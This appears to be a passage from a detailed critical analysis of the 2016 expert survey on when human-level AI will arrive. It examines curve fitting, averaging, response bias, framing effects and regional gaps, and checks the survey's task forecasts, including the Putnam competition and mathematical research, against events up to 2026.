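Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues later did. The height of the curve after *t* years is

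F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

The number *k* sets the shape of the curve, and *θ* stretches it along the time axis. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. For values of *k* above 1, the chance of HLMI arriving in any given year starts near zero, rises to a peak and then falls slowly. F(t) adds up these chances to give the probability that HLMI has arrived by year *t*. The average wait is *k* times *θ* years. The more confident a forecast is, the larger its *k* and the steeper its curve.

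The team chose *k* and *θ* for each respondent by least squares, finding the values that minimized the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the respondent's three points. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, it usually misses some of the points slightly.

Fitting a curve can also assign respondents opinions they never expressed. For example, a respondent might give HLMI a 2% chance of arriving within 10 years, 6% within 20 and 20% within 40. The gamma curve that best fits these answers reaches 50% after about 80 years. She may agree, or she may think HLMI has only a 30% chance of ever arriving, in which case there is no date by which she thinks it is 50% likely.

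Every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so fitting one turns doubt about whether HLMI will ever arrive into a prediction that it will arrive late. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues acknowledged in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that their own later survey had this problem. Müller and Bostrom had reported their "never" answers separately.

### What the average curve means

Grace and colleagues calculated the aggregate forecast by averaging the individual probabilities for each future year. The date usually quoted from the survey is when this average reaches 50%, which was 45 years after 2016.

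The average can mislead, as in this invented example with two respondents. One is nearly sure that HLMI will take about 20 years (*k* = 100, *θ* = 0.2), and the other that it will take about 100 (*k* = 100, *θ* = 1).

| Years from now | First respondent | Second respondent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 16% | 0% | 8% |
| 30 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 70 | 100% | 0.04% | 50% |
| 108 | 100% | 79% | 90% |

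The average reaches 10% a little after 18 years, when the first respondent's probability reaches 20%. That date would be the same if the second respondent expected HLMI in 1,000 years. In a larger group, if one person in ten is certain that HLMI will arrive by an early date, the average reaches 10% by that date even if the other nine rule it out.

The average then stays almost exactly at 50% for four decades and crosses 50% after about 40 years, when both respondents would regard the arrival of HLMI as practically impossible. The 50% date in this example is also very sensitive to small changes in the answers. It would fall to about 25 years if the second respondent gave even a 1% chance to HLMI within 20 years, and rise to about 78 years if the first gave a 1% chance to a wait of more than a century.

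With hundreds of respondents, other people's forecasts fill the gap and the curve rises smoothly, so the 50% date is much more stable. The early forecasters still strongly influence the 10% date. In the actual survey, the average reached 10% after 9 years, while the median respondent put 10% at 15 years in the fixed-probabilities form and 20 years in the fixed-years form.

Averaging is a reasonable way to combine forecasts. It gives the probability that a reader would hold if she picked one respondent at random and adopted that person's view, and it preserves the disagreement among respondents. It is a mistake, though, to describe the result as what a typical researcher believes. Grace described the method as averaging people's distributions, "or what we guess their distributions are like from three data points".

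Baobao Zhang and colleagues, including Dafoe from the 2016 survey, later preferred to draw a single curve from the median of everyone's *k* and the median of everyone's *θ*. They cited evidence that this method gives more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. When they reanalysed the 2016 answers this way, the 50% date moved only from 2061 to 2058.

The new method also has a problem when respondents disagree. For the two invented respondents, it gives *k* = 100 and *θ* = 0.6, a confident forecast of about 60 years that neither would accept. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) returned to the simple average of all the curves, which makes its results easier to compare with the original ones.

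Grace and colleagues also drew a 95% confidence interval around the average curve by bootstrapping. They took 10,000 random samples from the respondents, keeping each person's three answers together, and recalculated the average curve for each sample. In any one sample, some people could appear more than once and others not at all. The interval at each year covers the middle 95% of the results.

This interval shows how much the average might have changed if a different random set of similar researchers had replied. It doesn't measure the disagreement among researchers, which was much wider. It also assumes that those who replied were a random selection of those invited.

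### Were the respondents typical?

To test that assumption, the team used academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar to look up public information on respondents and on 399 randomly chosen authors who had not replied.

| | Respondents | Non-respondents | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean citations | 2,740 | 4,528 | 0.01 |
| Mean years since starting a PhD | 8.6 | 11.1 | 0.0001 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% | 0.02 |
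| First degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 0.28 |
| First degree in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | 0.31 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. Grace and colleagues called the differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin "small", which is a strange description of the differences in citations and seniority. Non-respondents had 65% more citations on average, and the gap is about the same on a logarithmic scale, so a few heavily cited researchers don't explain it. Women were also less likely to reply. If the 399 non-respondents are typical of everyone who didn't answer, about 15% of women replied, compared with about 27% of men.

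These traits matter for the forecasts only if they go with different opinions. In a regression on the individual forecasts, the team found that neither citations nor seniority clearly predicted when people expected HLMI. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect, but non-respondents were only about a quarter of a standard deviation ahead on citations and slightly more on seniority. Even with the largest effect the estimates plausibly allow, either gap would make their forecasts differ from respondents' by only about 10%, or four to five years on a forecast of 45 years.

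Region was the only personal trait that clearly predicted when respondents expected HLMI. Those who had studied in Asia expected it much sooner than those who had studied in North America. Weighting the regions to match everyone invited would bring the forecast forward by about 4%, or less than two years. The team could therefore rule out a large bias from the traits they measured, as they claimed, although respondents and non-respondents differed more than the team's word "small" suggests.

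But the check is weak evidence against other kinds of bias. Citations and seniority are poor guides to a person's views on HLMI, so even a close match on them would not have shown that respondents and non-respondents held similar views. Two researchers could have the same citation count, doctoral start year and country, while one finds human-level AI fascinating and the other thinks it absurd. If only the first replied, the table would not reveal the bias. Grace and colleagues accepted that they couldn't rule out bias from traits they hadn't measured.

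Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much thought they had given to when HLMI might arrive. A third answered "a little" or "very little", and only 8% chose "a great deal", the option for people with a particular interest in the subject. This suggests that few respondents were enthusiasts. It is unknown whether non-respondents had thought about it even less.

### 352 respondents or 406?

The comparison with non-respondents includes 406 respondents, although the paper reports 352 everywhere else and doesn't explain the difference. The difference may be due to people who gave up partway. Grace wrote that 355 people answered the question about how good or bad HLMI would be, and that they were three quarters of those who had agreed to take the survey, so about 470 people must have started.

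| Stage | People | Share of the 1,634 contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to take the survey | About 470 | 29% |
| Respondents in the demographic comparison | 406 | 25% |
| Answered the question on good and bad outcomes (page 3) | 355 | 22% |
| Respondents according to the paper | 352 | 22% |
| Answered questions on specific tasks (page 5) | About 300 | 18% |

The last row assumes that everyone who reached the task questions answered all four. Most likely, the 406 include people who answered something and then stopped, while the 352 are those who got further. This leaves three people unexplained, because 355 answered a question on page 3. The team may have removed the extra three when cleaning the data, or they may have come from an initial round of the survey, in which AI Impacts says a few people saw slightly different wording. Zhang and colleagues later recontacted "all 352 respondents",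 so the team evidently treated 352 as the final list.

The people who stopped partway matter more than the discrepancy. The invitation didn't mention the survey's subject, but the first page did, and about 120 people left between agreeing to take part and answering the question about outcomes. Some were no doubt short of time, but others may have thought the questions were silly, as Dreyfus had thought Müller and Bostrom's were. If the 406 include people who stopped early, the demographic check counted them as respondents, so it can't show whether they differed from those who carried on.

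## When the 2016 respondents expected human-level AI

As a group, the respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 9 years of 2016 and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. HLMI here has the survey's strict sense, which covers every task. Grace and colleagues calculated the group's forecast for the full automation of labour, which covers every occupation, in the same way. It was a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years, or by 2138.

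These two forecasts contradict each other. Every occupation consists of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, operates and explains risks. Machines that could do every task could therefore do every occupation, so full automation must be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date. But the respondents' 50% date for full automation was 77 years later than their 50% date for HLMI.

The two dates come from different people, so no respondent had to be inconsistent to produce this result. The team assigned the questions at random, so the two groups probably held similar views beforehand, and a gap this large almost certainly comes from how the team asked.

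### The answers before averaging

AI Impacts also published the median answers, which don't depend on fitted curves. In the table, the columns of years come from respondents who got the fixed-probabilities form, and the columns of percentages from those who got the fixed-years form.

| Event | Years until 10% chance | Years until 50% chance | Years until 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
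|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |
| Full automation of labour | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |

The last entry for HLMI covers 40 years because of the typing error in the questionnaire. Respondents would presumably have given at least 30% for 50 years. The team also asked when machines could do the work of retail salespeople, and the median estimate for an even chance was 13.5 years.

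Newspapers printed slightly later dates for these jobs, taken from the averaged curves: 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons.

The contradiction is clearest for the job of AI researcher. The median respondent who forecast that job gave a 50% chance of automating it within 50 years, while the median respondent who forecast HLMI gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task, including AI research, within 40. The gap was wider among respondents who supplied probabilities. They gave HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and the automation of AI research a 1% chance over the same period.

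### Asking for a year or for a probability

Two separate framing effects affected these figures. One appears even when the questions concern the same event. When the team asked for the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely, the median answer was 40 years away, but when they asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years, the median answer was 30%.

The difference between the two forms of the question generally grew for dates further in the future. For truck drivers, both forms gave a 50% chance at 10 years and differed only later. For surgeons, one form gave a 50% chance at 30 years and the other at 50 years. For AI researchers, respondents who supplied years put the 50% chance at 50 years, but those who supplied probabilities gave only a 10% chance by then.

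The 45-year figure for HLMI is an average over the two forms of the question. Online workers had shown the same pattern in the team's trials, so it probably comes more from how people answer such questions than from what AI researchers believe.

One possible cause is that asking for the year by which HLMI has a 90% chance of arriving implies that such a year exists. A respondent who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive may accept this and write "100 years". If she is instead asked how likely HLMI is within 20 years, she can write 0%. This would make the fixed-years form fairer to sceptics, but its longest period is 50 years, so it gives very little information about when a sceptic's probability would reach 50%.

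### Asking about every task or about a list of jobs

The other framing effect is much larger. According to Grace, respondents who were asked about jobs first forecast the automation of the four occupations. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, forecast that one too, and finally forecast full automation.

Respondents who went through this sequence gave a median of 90 years for an even chance of full automation, while those who answered the direct question about HLMI gave 40 years. Among those who supplied probabilities, the median chance within twenty years was 0.01% for full automation and 10% for HLMI. Grace called this a factor of a thousand, which is correct but makes the difference sound more exact than it is. A gap of about ten percentage points is a better description, because the factor would have been only a hundred if the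 median respondent had written 0.1% instead of 0.01%, and those two answers mean practically the same thing to most people.

The order of the questions is a likely reason the full-automation dates were later. Before respondents were asked about full automation, they had thought of a job that would be very hard to automate and estimated when it would be automated. Their median estimate for a 50% chance was 100 years. HLMI also requires machines to do the hardest task, but someone asked about it without first considering such a job may picture typical tasks. If so, the later dates fit both definitions better, because the people who gave them had considered the hard cases.

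The sequence could equally have made the dates too late. Someone who considers jobs one at a time may imagine engineers automating each one separately and forget that a machine able to learn most jobs might learn the rest quickly.

Respondents may also have understood "task" narrowly. Grace pointed out that the task "math research" should be easier to automate than the occupation "math researcher", because a job includes more than its best-known activity. A respondent who pictured HLMI as a machine that performs isolated exercises could reasonably expect whole jobs to take longer to automate. But workers also decide what to do next and deal with colleagues, so "every task" ought to include those activities.

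In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article on expert forecasts of AI, Alexander offered a more general explanation. He thought most respondents had no settled view and made one up on the spot, so small changes in wording could greatly change their answers. He compared them to people in a 2010 poll who were more willing to let "gays" than "homosexuals" serve in the military. Many of the researchers had spent their careers on problems such as computer vision or robot arms and might never have considered the question in those terms.

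This is plausible, and it fits the finding that a third of respondents had, by their own account, thought little or very little about when HLMI might arrive. But the 2010 poll changed only one word, while the 2016 team changed the wording, put five forecasts before the question and drew attention to employment, all at once. The team never asked anyone about all occupations without the list, so their data can't separate the explanations.

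The answers to the list also contradict each other slightly. The median estimate for a 50% chance of automation was 100 years for the occupation that respondents named as one that would be automated late, but 90 years for all occupations, which include that one. Unless people who skipped a question account for the difference, some respondents gave inconsistent answers within a minute or two.

Published sources give four different figures for the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation. The median answer in AI Impacts' table is 90 years. The averaged curves give 122 years, which Grace and colleagues rounded to 120 in their abstract. Their supplement gives a median of 100 years, with 50 years for a 10% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. Those three figures match AI Impacts' medians for the late occupation, so someone may have copied the wrong row.

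The 122-year figure is also the least reliable of these. Half the people behind it gave probabilities, and their median for the next 50 years was only 3%. To estimate when such a respondent would reach 50%, the team had to extend its curve far beyond the last date the survey asked about, so the estimate depends mostly on the shape of the curve.

### Extrapolating from progress so far

Grace and colleagues tried a third method that did not ask for a date. Some respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest and said how many years they had worked in it. They then estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. The economist Robin Hanson had used this approach before, and it had suggested much longer timelines than direct questions did.

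If a researcher has worked in an area for *n* years and thinks it has covered a fraction *f* of the distance, the remaining wait at the same pace is

n × (1 − f) / f

If a researcher has six years in the field, the median for this survey, and thinks her area has covered 10% of the distance in that time, the remaining 90% would take another 54 years at the same rate. AI Impacts published the dates implied by the 2016 answers as a graph, without a median.

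Small differences in the fraction greatly change the estimated wait. For the researcher with six years' experience, a wait of 45 years implies that 12% of the distance has been covered, and a wait of 122 years implies 5%. Few people could say confidently which percentage is more accurate, so this method could support either of the survey's main dates.

Extrapolating at a constant pace has two further weaknesses. About two thirds of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and about a tenth thought it had been faster in the first. If progress continues to speed up, the extrapolated dates are too late. But they could also be too early, because human-level performance in one area is much less than HLMI, which depends on progress in the slowest area.

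### Asia and North America

The respondents' views also differed by where they had taken their first degree. The averaged curve reached 50% for HLMI after 30 years among those who had studied in Asia and after 74 years among those who had studied in North America. The gap was similar between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). "Asian" is a loose label for the first group, because many of these researchers had since moved elsewhere to study or work.

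The team checked the gap with a regression on the logarithm of each person's wait until an even chance of HLMI, so a coefficient *b* multiplies the wait by e^*b*. Respondents who had studied in North America gave waits about 2.9 times as long as those who had studied in Asia (coefficient 1.05; 95% range for the multiple roughly 1.9 to 4.3). Those who had studied in Europe gave waits about 1.7 times as long as those who had studied in Asia (coefficient 0.52). Respondents who supplied years gave waits about 0.7 times as long as those who supplied probabilities (coefficient −0.34).

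The regression also gives a typical wait for each combination. These figures are for a man with average citations and seniority:

| First degree in | Respondent supplied years | Respondent supplied probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 27 years | 38 years |
| Europe | 46 years | 65 years |
| North America | 78 years | 110 years |

Researchers one standard deviation above average in citations predicted a wait for human-level AI about 10% shorter, and those one standard deviation above average in seniority predicted a wait about 10% longer, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The most cited and most experienced researchers therefore showed no distinct view that readers could favor over the average forecast.

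Grace and colleagues did not explain the regional gap. The respondents all published at the same two conferences and could read the same papers, so differences in technical knowledge seem unlikely to explain a gap this large. It might reflect different attitudes to technology, or different ideas of how demanding "every task" is.

The regional gap was proportionally smaller when the survey asked about a list of jobs. Respondents who had studied in Asia put the 50% date for full automation 104 years away, compared with 131 years for Europe and 169 for North America. The North American wait was therefore 1.6 times the Asian one, compared with 2.5 times for HLMI. For automating the job of AI researcher, the European group gave the earliest date, at 80 years, followed by Asia at 109 and North America at 124. The choice of question could also matter more than the region, since the Asian group's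 date for full automation was 30 years later than the North American group's date for HLMI.

Few respondents seem to have known how much they disagreed with each other. The team asked some of them how far their view of when HLMI would exist differed from the typical AI researcher's, and more than half chose "not much", the lowest of three options. Some were no doubt right, because people in the middle of a wide spread can be close to the typical view. But they had little to judge by, since no large survey of their field existed. Many probably assumed that their colleagues thought as they did. This is a good reason to distrust claims by any researcher, worried or not, about when "the field" expects HLMI.

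### From 2040 to 2057

Grace thought the plain median from the fixed-probabilities form, which she gave as 2057, was the figure most comparable to those from earlier surveys. The earlier surveys she knew of had medians between 2035 and 2050. She found the later date surprising after several years of fast progress in machine learning, but less so given the 2016 survey's stricter definition of human-level AI.

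In a June 2017 review on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander thought the difference in samples was a more likely reason. He pointed out that the TOP100, the most mainstream group in the Müller–Bostrom survey, gave a date closer to the 2016 survey's.

The two medians are closer when measured in years from each survey. The TOP100 median of 2050 was 37 years away when Müller and Bostrom asked, and the 2016 median was 40 years away. The 2016 respondents therefore predicted nearly the same wait under a much harder definition. They may have thought three years of progress made up for the harder definition. Or they may have paid little attention to the definition and given a number that sounded reasonable, which would also help explain the framing effects.

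In his later article, Alexander discussed a version of this idea called Platt's Law: forecasts of transformative AI always seem to put it about 30 years away. That is soon enough to interest the audience but too far off for anyone to hold the forecaster to it. He admitted that the survey's figures of 45 and 122 years do not fit the law, but suspected that respondents were still choosing a number that sounded sensible.

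MIT Technology Review had proposed something similar in 2017. According to AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI*, the magazine warned that an answer of "40 years" could be suspect because a respondent's working life would end at about that time. AI Impacts found no evidence for this, and the regression doesn't support it either. If researchers placed HLMI at the end of their careers, the more senior ones should have given earlier dates, but theirs were if anything slightly later.

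### Headlines and critics

Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research, ranked the paper by Grace and colleagues 16th among the most discussed articles of 2017. AI Impacts listed 23 outlets that had covered the survey. Most summarised the findings, and many stressed the difference between Asian and North American respondents.

Some of the coverage misreported the probabilities. The Independent opened its report by stating that experts believe AI "will be better than humans at all tasks within 45 years", and mentioned only further down that they gave this a 50% chance. It also wrote that 10% of the experts believed HLMI would arrive within nine years, mistaking a 10% probability for a share of respondents. Naked Security had made the same mistake with the Müller–Bostrom figures two years earlier. The group had given a 90% chance that HLMI would not arrive within those nine years,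 which ended in 2025 without it.

Other outlets printed both dates without noticing the conflict. According to AI Impacts' summary, TechRepublic reported a 50% chance of AI exceeding human ability at all jobs within 45 years and a 50% chance of AI automating all jobs within 122 years. The occupations question was about when the machines "could be built", so slow adoption should not have affected the answers, though a reader would naturally conclude that the machines will exist by 2061 and that employers will take another 77 years to adopt them.

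Grace and colleagues are partly responsible. They put both dates in one sentence of their abstract without a warning. In the body of the paper, they called the question about occupations "logically similar" to the one about HLMI but did not explain that the answers were in the wrong order. Grace explained this in her blog post of 8 June 2017, after the first news stories had appeared.

Some people also objected that 2060 was far too late or far too early. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Yet another misguided prediction about AI* (2017), a post on a Utrecht University project blog, reported that Elon Musk expected human-level AI around 2030 to 2040. The blogger rejected both forecasts and argued that present-day kinds of computer would never write good poems, do philosophy, mourn or show compassion. Some of these might fall under the survey's exemption for tasks in which being human is an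 intrinsic advantage, but philosophy and poetry probably would not. A researcher who held this view could not express it in the averaged forecast, because every fitted curve eventually reaches 100%.

In 2017, the most useful criticism of the dates came from Alexander's review, in which he disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend. He wrote that the gap between the two questions "makes it hard to argue AI experts actually have a strong opinion on this", and that the averages hid how much individuals differed. Some thought human-level AI was practically certain by 2035, while others gave it at most a 20% chance by 2100.

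He also asked why respondents expected full automation about forty years after the automation of AI research, the last job on the published chart at about 80 years. He wondered whether they had some other job in mind. They did, because the team had asked each of them to name one, though the paper doesn't mention this. He reasonably suggested that researchers put their own job so late because they know its difficulties from daily work. But he also treated AI research as harder to automate than mathematical research, a comparison between a job and a single task that Grace warned against.

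Alexander made a more serious mistake when he wrote that half the experts saw at least a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years. The figure of a 10% chance within nine years comes from the average of the respondents' forecast curves. In both forms of the question, the median respondent put a 10% chance at least 15 years away, so fewer than half held the view he described.

The 2061 date therefore comes from one question, averaged over two forms that gave different results and over regions whose answers differed by decades. If the team had given the question about occupations equal weight, the 50% date would have fallen between 2061 and 2138. The answers were more consistent about the near future, because under every wording the median respondent gave human-level AI at most a small chance of arriving within ten years.

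Alexander thought the survey was still informative because it refuted people who claimed that no serious researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050. He was right, since even the respondents who supplied probabilities gave HLMI a median chance of 10% by 2036. But he overstated the result when he added that a few dozen of the experts were completely certain of it by 2050. Half the sample answered the fixed-probabilities form, which included no probability above 90%, so any such certainty in that half came from the curves fitted to their answers.

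## The 2016 forecasts for single tasks, checked against events

The respondents also forecast when AI would be able to do 32 tasks narrower than HLMI. Many of those dates have passed, so these forecasts can be checked, while the HLMI forecasts can't be yet. Grace and colleagues called the tasks milestones and expected them to provide evidence about how reliable individual experts were. Each respondent judged only four, so the tasks are a better test of the group than of any one person.

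The questionnaire defined a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. As with HLMI, the team averaged the fitted curves from both forms of the question. The averages gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

### Ten of the tasks

Two people graded the whole list in 2023. Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, judged which tasks AI had publicly achieved by February of that year, and Alexander gave his own verdicts in his article on expert forecasts. The table uses their verdicts for everything except mathematics, where AI has made a lot of progress since.

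| Task | People asked | Years to even odds | Forecast date | Achieved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 37 | 3.6 | Start of 2020 | Yes, 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | 30 | 5.6 | Start of 2022 | Not by February 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time, from a video of the screen | 24 | 6 | Mid-2022 | Not by February 2023 (disputed) |
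| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 42 | 8 | Mid-2024 | Not by February 2023 (disputed) |
| Write simple algorithms in Python from examples | 36 | 8.2 | Summer 2024 | Yes, 2021 (disputed) |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 42 | 9.6 | Start of 2026 | Yes, 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 42 | 17.6 | Start of 2034 | Not by February 2023 |
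| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 27 | 33 | 2049 | Not by February 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 45 | 33.8 | 2050 | Nearly or fully, December 2025 |
| Routinely produce publishable mathematical research | 31 | 43.4 | 2059 | In part, 2026 |

The poker forecast was almost exactly right. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat a group of players that included a World Series of Poker champion. Pluribus did not enter that tournament, but the question only required play good enough to win it.

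Laundry folding fell behind the forecast. Alexander's table describes the task as folding "as well as the best humans", which is harder than the survey question, but Levermore found that no robot had matched even ordinary people. To count, a robot would have to fold quickly as well as neatly.

StarCraft is harder to grade. By 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players, but it could not reliably beat the champions, and it did not play from a video of the screen. Levermore first counted the task as achieved, then reversed this in a correction to *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. The forecast could still be defended, because a task counts as "feasible" if a lab could achieve it within a year if it chose to, and DeepMind might have fixed both shortcomings in that time.

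In early 2023, bilingual people who compared machine translations with their own disagreed about which were better. The forecast date was more than a year later, so their judgments can't show that the forecast was wrong.

Language models can write quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list, but the system in the Python question was to be "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. The public code used to train models contains many copies of quicksort. Levermore still counted the task as achieved, which is reasonable if "given" refers to what the user types. But a neighbouring question in the AI Impacts list is about a system that learns to sort "without being given the form of the solution", and there, training on records of a sorting program at work counts as giving much of that form away. If "given" includes training data in both questions, ordinary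 language models don't qualify.

Levermore had not found a machine-written history essay with high marks by February 2023, but he later commented that he thought GPT-4, released that March, met the standard. Alexander counted the task as achieved in 2023 and called the forecast exactly right, because the median respondent who supplied a year had put even odds at seven years, or 2023. Respondents who supplied probabilities reached even odds only at 20 years, which would make the essay 13 years early, and the averaged forecast was 2026, which would make it three years early.

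The Go forecast depends even more on the form of the question. People who gave years had a median answer of 8.5 years, while those who gave probabilities put the chance at only 25% within 20 years. The task is also much harder than beating the champions, which AlphaGo had already done. According to estimates in the questionnaire, AlphaGo had played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 in his life.

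The forecast for a best-selling novel written by a machine will be hard to judge even when one appears, because sales depend on publicity as well as quality. A machine could write a good enough book that few people buy, or a poor one that sells as a curiosity.

### The Putnam competition

The Putnam is a six-hour exam of 12 problems for undergraduates in North America. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would match the exam's best entrants within ten years.

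On 6 December 2025, nine and a half years after the survey, the start-up Axiom gave the problems to its program AxiomProver while students were sitting the exam. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the program solved all 12, eight of them within the exam time. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that it solved the other four over the following days. The program wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Axiom published them.

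The best student scored 110 out of 120 and the median score was 2, according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA)'s *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). Eight perfect solutions would earn 80 points, which ranked 19th among more than 4,300 entrants in the MAA's *2025 Putnam Announcement of Winners* (2026). So AxiomProver did extremely well within the exam time but did not match the top five students, who scored 99 or more. With a few extra days, it beat every entrant. It spent 518 minutes on one problem, longer than the students had for all 12.

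The survey question didn't mention a time limit, so a lenient grader would say that AI reached this milestone about 24 years early. A strict grader would require a top score within six hours, but even by that standard, 2050 now looks far too late.

Other teams soon repeated the result. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reports 12 correct solutions with internet search turned off, so the system could not look up answers. Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, also report all 12, using Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their system first tries to prove a theorem directly. If that fails, it breaks the theorem into smaller claims, uses Lean to check that these would together prove the theorem, and then works on each in turn. On its own, the same model failed on every problem in 128 attempts at a complete Lean proof.

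AxiomProver's result is still the most convincing of the three, because the program received the problems before anyone could have published solutions.

### Mathematical research

The question about research set a much higher standard. AI would have to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top journals, and come up with the theorems itself.

Publishability looks like the easiest of these conditions to meet. In May 2026 Axiom said that five leading journals had accepted proofs from its program (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026), although people wrote the articles. That month an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. OpenAI sent the proof to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an article on a company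 website. OpenAI later released ten more results with Lean proofs, which only AI agents had reviewed when noze described them. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians intended.

It is harder to judge how independently the systems work. First Proof is a set of unpublished research problems that mathematicians use to test AI. OpenAI says in *First Proof submissions* that it ran its model with limited supervision, but that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising. In September 2026 OpenAI also had to deny that two mathematicians' work had influenced another of its proofs (Scientific American, 2026).

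In June 2026, it was still doubtful whether AI met the forecast's "routinely" condition. The best AI scored 6 out of 10 on a new First Proof set. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that this fell short of top mathematicians. OpenAI has announced further results since, so this score may be out of date.

In most of these cases, people chose the problem. Erdős posed one, mathematicians set the First Proof questions, and researchers give AxiomProver the statements it works on. So these results don't show that AI meets the whole definition, but they came more than thirty years before the forecast date.

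### Levermore's score

Levermore measured the forecasts with a Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

where *p* is the probability that the forecasters gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Giving 10% to something that happens costs 0.81, while giving 10% to something that doesn't costs 0.01. Anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

He used only the medians from respondents who supplied years, because the earliest date in the other form of the question, ten years after the survey, had not yet arrived. About 6.5 years had passed since the survey. He subtracted one for the lab's year of work and took the probabilities at 5.5 years. If that point fell between two of the dates respondents gave, he used the lower of the two probabilities. If it fell before the 10% date, he used 10%.

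| Probability used in the score | Tasks | Achieved by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore estimated that respondents had expected about nine tasks to be achieved by then, and he counted ten. Multiplying every forecast wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (his post gives both figures), and dividing by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. He concluded that the respondents had judged the overall pace fairly well.

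That conclusion is sound, but the score is much weaker evidence that the respondents knew which tasks would come first. Someone who expected nine of the 32 tasks to be achieved, but had no idea which ones, could have given every task a 28% chance and scored 0.22. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, which gave 0.31, but he did this only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The respondents therefore had some idea of the order, but their separate forecasts scored hardly better than a single probability applied to all 32 tasks.

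Levermore thought his rounding had been unfair to the experts, but linear interpolation between their answers gives a score of 0.22, which is no better than the score with rounding.

The verdicts affect the score more. He changed StarCraft from achieved to unachieved and explaining a machine's moves in a game from unachieved to achieved, which left the total at ten but raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Counting the essay as achieved too would raise it to 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 that the flat 28% forecast would then score.

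### Early in language, late in games

Alexander reported that six tasks had come earlier than their even-odds dates and six later. But by the dates in his own table, eight were late or overdue. Either way, he found no strong bias towards optimism or pessimism across the list.

The early tasks differed in kind from the late ones. The six early tasks were transcribing speech, writing Python, reconstructing a scene from video, explaining moves in a game and answering two kinds of difficult question. The five overdue tasks were playing StarCraft, playing Angry Birds, learning Atari games quickly, folding laundry and telephone banking. Levermore likewise found that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding and more slowly in games and robotics.

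The evidence on robotics is limited, though. Only three tasks needed a robot: folding laundry, assembling any LEGO set and outrunning the fastest people over five kilometres. Among respondents who gave a year, the median forecast for a 50% chance of success was ten years for both LEGO and the race, so only laundry was overdue in 2023.

The game results may also be weaker evidence about AI's ability. Respondents forecast what a well-funded lab could do, but the graders mostly looked at what labs had done. The median respondent was 90% sure that AI would beat the best Angry Birds players within six years. It had not, but few labs had much reason to spend a year on the game.

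The largest known error is now in mathematics, where the forecast was too late, as the forecasts for language and code were. But by 2026, a forecast for 2050 can be shown wrong only if the event has come early, so the Putnam result doesn't prove that long forecasts generally run late. Five tasks had averaged forecasts more than 15 years away. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chances of these tasks being achieved within ten years were 20%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 1%. If the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one being achieved in that time was about 36%.

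### Why the record says little about HLMI

Levermore thought his result should make sceptics trust the experts' unresolved forecasts slightly more, but he warned that accuracy over a few years may not carry over to decades. The date of HLMI also depends on whichever task takes machines longest, so respondents could be right about every other task and still miss HLMI by decades.

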